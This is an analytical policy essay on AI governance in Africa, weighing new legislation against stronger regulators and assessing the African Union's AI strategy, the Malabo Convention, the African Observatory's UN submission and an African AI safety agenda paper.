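A central question is whether a government should legislate now or build up its regulators first. One argument for legislating now is that regulators rarely get money for powers they don't have. South Africa's Information Regulator started with little more than its Act, and without the Act there would have been nothing to build on. A statute can also change behaviour that no regulator ever checks. A lender's lawyers will read it before the lender signs a contract with a software vendor, and they may insist on a right to inspect the model, which Naledi's lender may not have had. A statute is also harder to undo, because only Parliament can repeal an Act, whereas Malatsi ended the draft policy with a brief notice in the gazette.

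Lesotho is a counterexample because it has a data protection act but no commission to apply it. An unenforced law may be worse than none, because companies learn that they can ignore it while the government can claim to have dealt with the problem. Inexperience also leads to vague rules. An authority that had worked through twenty complaints like Naledi's would know what a useful explanation contains, and Parliament could write that into a statute.

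Staffing is another reason to start with institutions. South Africa's seven proposed bodies would have recruited from the same small pool of specialists that the Information Regulator already struggles to keep. DLA Piper recommends using existing laws and regulators where possible. That preference is unsurprising, since the firm's business clients would have to comply with any new rules, and it also complains that the draft would have disappointed AI developers. But the overlapping responsibilities in the draft suggest that the firm is right about duplication.

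Adeleke takes no side in his message, and the Center's "cart before the horse" article is by Abdella and Alayande, not him. The outcomes-based regulation that he explored with Akinwale complicates the choice. Such a law is fairly quick to write, since it can simply require, for instance, that credit models do not disadvantage women. But it is harder to enforce, because the regulator has to measure the outcome rather than just check whether the lender filed the right form. A government that legislated this way before building up its regulator would make the regulator's job harder.

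Whether the law or the regulator comes first matters less for South Africa than the argument suggests, because the country already has a relevant law and a regulator. The Information Regulator could issue guidance on section 71 without waiting for the new policy, and its experience would help whoever drafts an AI Act. Parliament could then add a few duties, such as the plain-language notice, and assign them to existing bodies. Lesotho needs a commission before it needs another statute. A government that has to set up a regulator and pass a law at the same time could delay the law's duties until the regulator has a budget. A finance ministry that disliked the law could then block it indefinitely by withholding the money, so the Act should also set a date when the duties begin even if the regulator still has no budget.

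## The African Union's strategy and proposals for continental oversight

Lesotho has a little over two million people and may never be able to pay for staff who can examine a credit model, even if it appoints its data protection commission. Small states therefore have good reason to share this work with their neighbours, and the African Union is the obvious body to organise it.

### What the African Union asks of governments

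The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has fifteen areas of action, and governance is the first. Rachel Adams was one of the lead drafters, according to the Center. The strategy sensibly starts with ordinary law, advising governments to enact and fully apply laws on data protection, consumer protection, competition and access to information, and to amend them where AI causes harm that they don't cover. It then advises governments to look for gaps in areas such as protections for gig workers, standards for the AI that public bodies buy, and approval of AI as a medical device.

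The African Union wants countries to have independent institutions that oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and offer redress. It also recommends public registers of AI systems, listing the people each system may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. If South Africa had such a register and it covered private lenders, Naledi could have looked up where to send her letter.

The strategy also includes two new continental bodies. An Advisory Board would do research and give governments technical help. An independent AI Ethics Board would review applications from research groups that want to build large new systems with significant effects on African societies. The proposal does not mention a penalty for groups that don't apply, and the groups most likely to build such systems work in the United States and China.

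Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out the strategy, mainly through their own national strategies. The African Union Commission, the organisation's executive arm, is to write a five-year implementation plan. The African Union's agencies and the continent's regional blocs would train and advise governments, although the drafters acknowledge that their staff need training too. The passage on raising money contains no figures.

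The first phase runs from 2025 to the end of 2026 and covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and the Advisory Board. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects begins in 2028.

The strategy is not legally binding, and it gives the African Union no power to fine companies or order parliaments to fund regulators. The African Union can publish comparisons, and it plans an AI readiness index and a public dashboard of progress, which might embarrass a few governments into acting. The drafters also recommend that the Observatory support the strategy's implementation. The Observatory is a reasonable choice, but it belongs to the Center that Adams runs, so one drafter's own organisation stood to benefit from the recommendation.

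### The Malabo Convention

The African Union has tried binding rules before. It adopted the Malabo Convention in 2014 to harmonise national rules on personal data, electronic commerce and cybersecurity. The treaty received its fifteenth ratification only in 2023 and came into force that June. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori describe its influence as limited because only 15 of the 55 member states had ratified it when they wrote.

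More than twenty countries had apparently passed data protection laws without joining the treaty, based on Okolo's count of those laws, so dislike of privacy law does not explain the delay. Governments seem more willing to pass a privacy law than to accept an obligation to other states to keep it.

Ministers approved an outline of the AI strategy in November 2023, and the Executive Council adopted the finished text in July 2024. That took eight months, compared with nine years for the convention, probably mainly because the strategy is not binding.

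### What the African Union has delivered so far

The strategy's first phase is almost over, and its record is mixed. The African Union has appointed an advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance, in line with the strategy's call for an expert group on peace and security. National strategies have also spread. The African Union counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy in 2024. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u count over a dozen countries with some kind of national AI policy and report that Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled draft AI laws. The two counts use different definitions, and some of these governments would have acted without prompting from the African Union.

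Other countries are behind schedule. In *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, Whitehead (2026) reported on 30 November that officials and development partners had reviewed Gabon's draft, so the strategy's first year will have passed before it is final. South Africa has withdrawn its draft policy and started again.

It is unclear whether the Commission has finished its five-year implementation plan or whether the Advisory Board and the Ethics Board exist. The 2027 review should settle both questions first.

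### The Observatory's diagnosis

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Spiniello writes in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (2026) that it aimed to broaden a debate in which countries with less AI capacity have had little influence. The African Observatory on Responsible AI sent a written submission after consulting experts. Adeleke is one of more than forty people on the attendance list, along with four from Meta, one from Google and one from Uganda's data protection office. The submission is a collective text, and the list does not show who argued for what.

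Adeleke argues that Africa has many national and regional frameworks for AI but no clear continental mandate to enforce them. Companies may therefore look for the country with the weakest rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. The lack of a mandate also stalls implementation, accountability and funding. As a result, initiatives "start from ground zero, build up, run out of funds, and collapse", and the next one repeats the cycle. Promising AI products also rarely get past the pilot stage, because many developers have no supervised way to test and expand them.

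The point about arbitrage needs more support. The Observatory gives no example of a company that moved to escape a strict regulator, and a lender like Naledi's could not easily do so because its customers are in South Africa. The lender's software vendor could more plausibly avoid regulation by processing South Africans' data in a country with no working authority.

The cycle of collapse is more plausible, but a mandate would not necessarily end it. Lesotho has the law but still lacks the commission, and a continental body could likewise have strong legal powers but unfilled posts.

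### What each proposal would need

The Observatory's main proposal is a permanent body to coordinate AI governance and pool funding. It could be part of AUDA-NEPAD, part of Smart Africa, or a new institution. AUDA-NEPAD already does similar work, so it would mainly need more staff and a steady budget. Smart Africa's AI Council brings governments together with companies and civil society groups, and it would need rules to keep companies out of decisions about their own regulation. For a new institution, member states would have to agree on its powers, location and funding.

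The Observatory identifies a lack of enforceable mandates as a problem, but the coordinating body it proposes would also lack one. To give the body enforcement powers, member states would have to agree on another treaty or grant those powers under their national laws, and the submission covers neither option.

A pooled fund with many contributors and an independent committee would weaken the link between a donor and any one project, an advantage that the Observatory does not mention. When a single company pays for a single project, as Google did with the training playbook, readers have to wonder how much influence it had. Such a fund would need donors willing to give up control over how their money is spent, and many are not.

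The cheapest proposal is to connect institutions that already exist. The Observatory wants the UN to work with the Network of African National Human Rights Institutions to turn general principles into oversight in each country. It also praises the Network of African Data Protection Authorities for working to keep national privacy rules compatible. If the model that refused Naledi ran on servers in Kenya, South Africa's regulator could ask its Kenyan counterpart to inspect it. Both countries' laws would have to allow the regulators to share evidence, and the Kenyan authority, which is also short of money, would need to have staff available. Human rights commissions could look for discrimination across many cases, but they would need statisticians.

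The Observatory also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision. Kenya, Egypt and South Africa already have them in areas such as financial technology. A sandbox can give the regulator access to a model before launch, which a complaint rarely does. To run one, the regulator needs legal authority to relax rules temporarily, staff to monitor the tests, and a firm date for the normal rules to return. A small authority would probably take those staff from investigations.

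The last proposal is training for the public sector. The Observatory argues that governments cannot meet the goals in their AI strategies until public servants have the necessary tools and knowledge. This is true, but governments would also need to provide permanent posts for trained staff to return to, and salaries that keep them there.

### Two tensions in the submission

The Observatory seems undecided about whether Africa needs a new institution. It offers a "purpose-built body" as one option, but ends by arguing for stronger and better-connected platforms "rather than creating new regional instruments". The two passages can be reconciled, since an instrument usually means a legal text. A unit inside AUDA-NEPAD would fit both.

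Existing institutions look like a better choice than a new one, because many bodies already have a say on AI and another would compete with them for the same few specialists. Whitehead (2026), in *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum*, describes French-speaking Africa as building a "fourth AI rulebook". Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, reports on another new council that will advise African governments on technology rules.

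The submission is also ambiguous about how much should be binding. The Observatory asks the UN to collect best practices and flexible frameworks rather than pursue "granular, prescriptive rules". It then calls for red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention, and later for enforceable minimum standards. These demands are compatible if there are few red lines. For instance, a convention could prohibit lenders from relying on software whose decisions nobody can explain to the applicant, and let each country decide what a good explanation contains. But the Observatory names no red lines, so readers can't tell where the flexibility would end. Meta and Google attended the consultation and may well prefer flexible guidance, but their attendance doesn't show that they asked for it, and the submission still includes the call for red lines.

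### Adeleke on harmonised rules

Adeleke wrote *AI and International Trade* (2024) under his own name after speaking on a panel at the World Trade Organization's 2024 Public Forum. He argues for harmonising regulations across Africa to encourage innovation and reduce compliance costs. He also calls for fairer data governance, and for technology transfers to make up for shortages of infrastructure and skills.

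The argument for harmonised rules is mainly economic. A startup that sells in ten countries would rather follow one set of rules than ten. The Observatory's submission makes a similar point about businesses that want to expand across borders, but it calls for interoperability, which is less demanding than making rules nearly the same everywhere. Harmonised rules would also help regulators, because one authority could reuse another's analysis of the same product. However, 55 governments might agree only on the weakest rules they could all accept. Adeleke does not appear to have said how strict the common rules should be.

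Meta commissioned a report on a similar subject, "Towards AI Governance Alignment in Africa, Middle East, and Turkiye", from the Global Center on AI Governance, which lists it among its partnerships for 2025/26. It is unclear whether Adeleke wrote any of it. In its submission to the UN, the Observatory cites its work on alignment in this region, apparently the same project, as "necessary background" to efforts that include addressing the market dominance of frontier AI. The submission does not mention that Meta paid for the work, and it should have.

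### The human rights commission's study

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights may offer a quicker route to binding limits. In Resolution 473 of 2021, the Commission called on states to keep AI compatible with the African Charter and under human control, and committed to a study of AI that would develop standards.

Almost every African state has joined the Charter, so if the Commission interprets the rights in it as applying to AI, states would not need to ratify a new treaty. Governments would still have to act on the interpretation. Adeleke reviewed drafts of the study but did not lead it, so any standards in it are the Commission's.

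### The African AI safety paper

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) contains the most ambitious plan for new institutions. Adeleke is seventh of the paper's 25 authors, and the Center credits his colleague Samuel Segun with leading the work.

The paper's best-known figure is that only 26.8% of the African states measured (11 of 41) showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Researchers collected the data for the first edition of the Center's Global Index between November 2021 and November 2023, before the African Union adopted its strategy, so the figure cannot show whether the strategy has worked. The threshold was also low, because a country counted even if the researchers found activity only by non-state groups. Only Kenya had evidence in all three categories (government frameworks, government actions and non-state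 activity), and part of that evidence was a digital masterplan that mentions the need for a future AI plan.

Segun and colleagues have five recommendations:

- an approach to AI safety based on human rights, with legal safeguards for the most vulnerable people
- an African AI Safety Institute to test locally developed models and study risks
- public education about AI, from schools to policymakers
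- an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years

The forum would draft model regulations, publish a yearly report on incidents and gaps, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African users. Those negotiations could be valuable to countries too small to get their own meeting with Google.

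The early warning system is the most troubling of the five. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio in real time so that authorities could act quickly against harmful content. Elsewhere in the paper, Segun and colleagues warn that African governments may use facial recognition against their opponents, and mention activists' fears in Zimbabwe and Uganda. Such governments could also use a system that flags "incendiary narratives" in local languages against their opponents. The system needs an independent operator and strict limits on who sees the alerts, but the recommendation includes neither.

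Part of the plan is under way. With Canadian and British funding, the Center and the University of Cape Town have set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which does research, policy work and training. It may grow into something like the proposed institute, but for now it is a research partnership, not a public body.

Segun and colleagues conclude that the success of the African Union's strategy depends on whether member states are willing and able to turn its principles into enforceable rules. They also find little in it on technical safety measures. Adams helped to write both the paper and the strategy.

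### Market leverage and limited means

Even if all of this is right, foreign AI companies may have little reason to follow African rules. Spiniello notes that European rules reach companies abroad because access to the European market is valuable. The African Union puts the combined GDP of its planned single market at about $3.4 trillion, a fraction of the European Union's, and Segun and colleagues report that Africa has about 2% of the world's data centres. A company that disliked an African rule might leave, which could hurt its African customers more than the company.

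This objection is right about the largest AI models, since African regulators are unlikely to change how an American company trains them. But most enforcement doesn't depend on changing how models are trained. The Information Regulator can order a local lender such as Naledi's to explain a decision wherever the model runs. If lenders in five large African economies had to secure a right to inspect the models they rent, vendors would have to offer one or lose those customers. Governments can apply the same pressure when they buy AI, which makes procurement standards one of the most useful items in the African Union's strategy. Nigeria also fined Meta without the backing of a continental institution.

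A small group of large markets could therefore achieve a good deal without waiting for all 55 member states. Spiniello is more interested in influence over international rules, and sees the strategy as a way for African countries to coordinate their positions before the final stages of negotiations. Coordination takes few resources, but it gives them influence over treaties rather than directly over companies. Adeleke does not appear to have responded to the leverage objection.

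The complaint that continental ambitions exceed the available means is harder to answer, because the African Union's plan and Segun and colleagues' plan for a safety institute both look too large for now. The African Union planned to start work in all fifteen areas within two years, with no stated budget. Segun and colleagues want their institute to evaluate the world's most advanced models, but Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

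A much more realistic option would be a shared team of perhaps a dozen investigators and statisticians whom national authorities could borrow for difficult cases. AUDA-NEPAD could host the team, and national laws would have to let its members see case files. Lesotho could use the team once it had a commission to request help.
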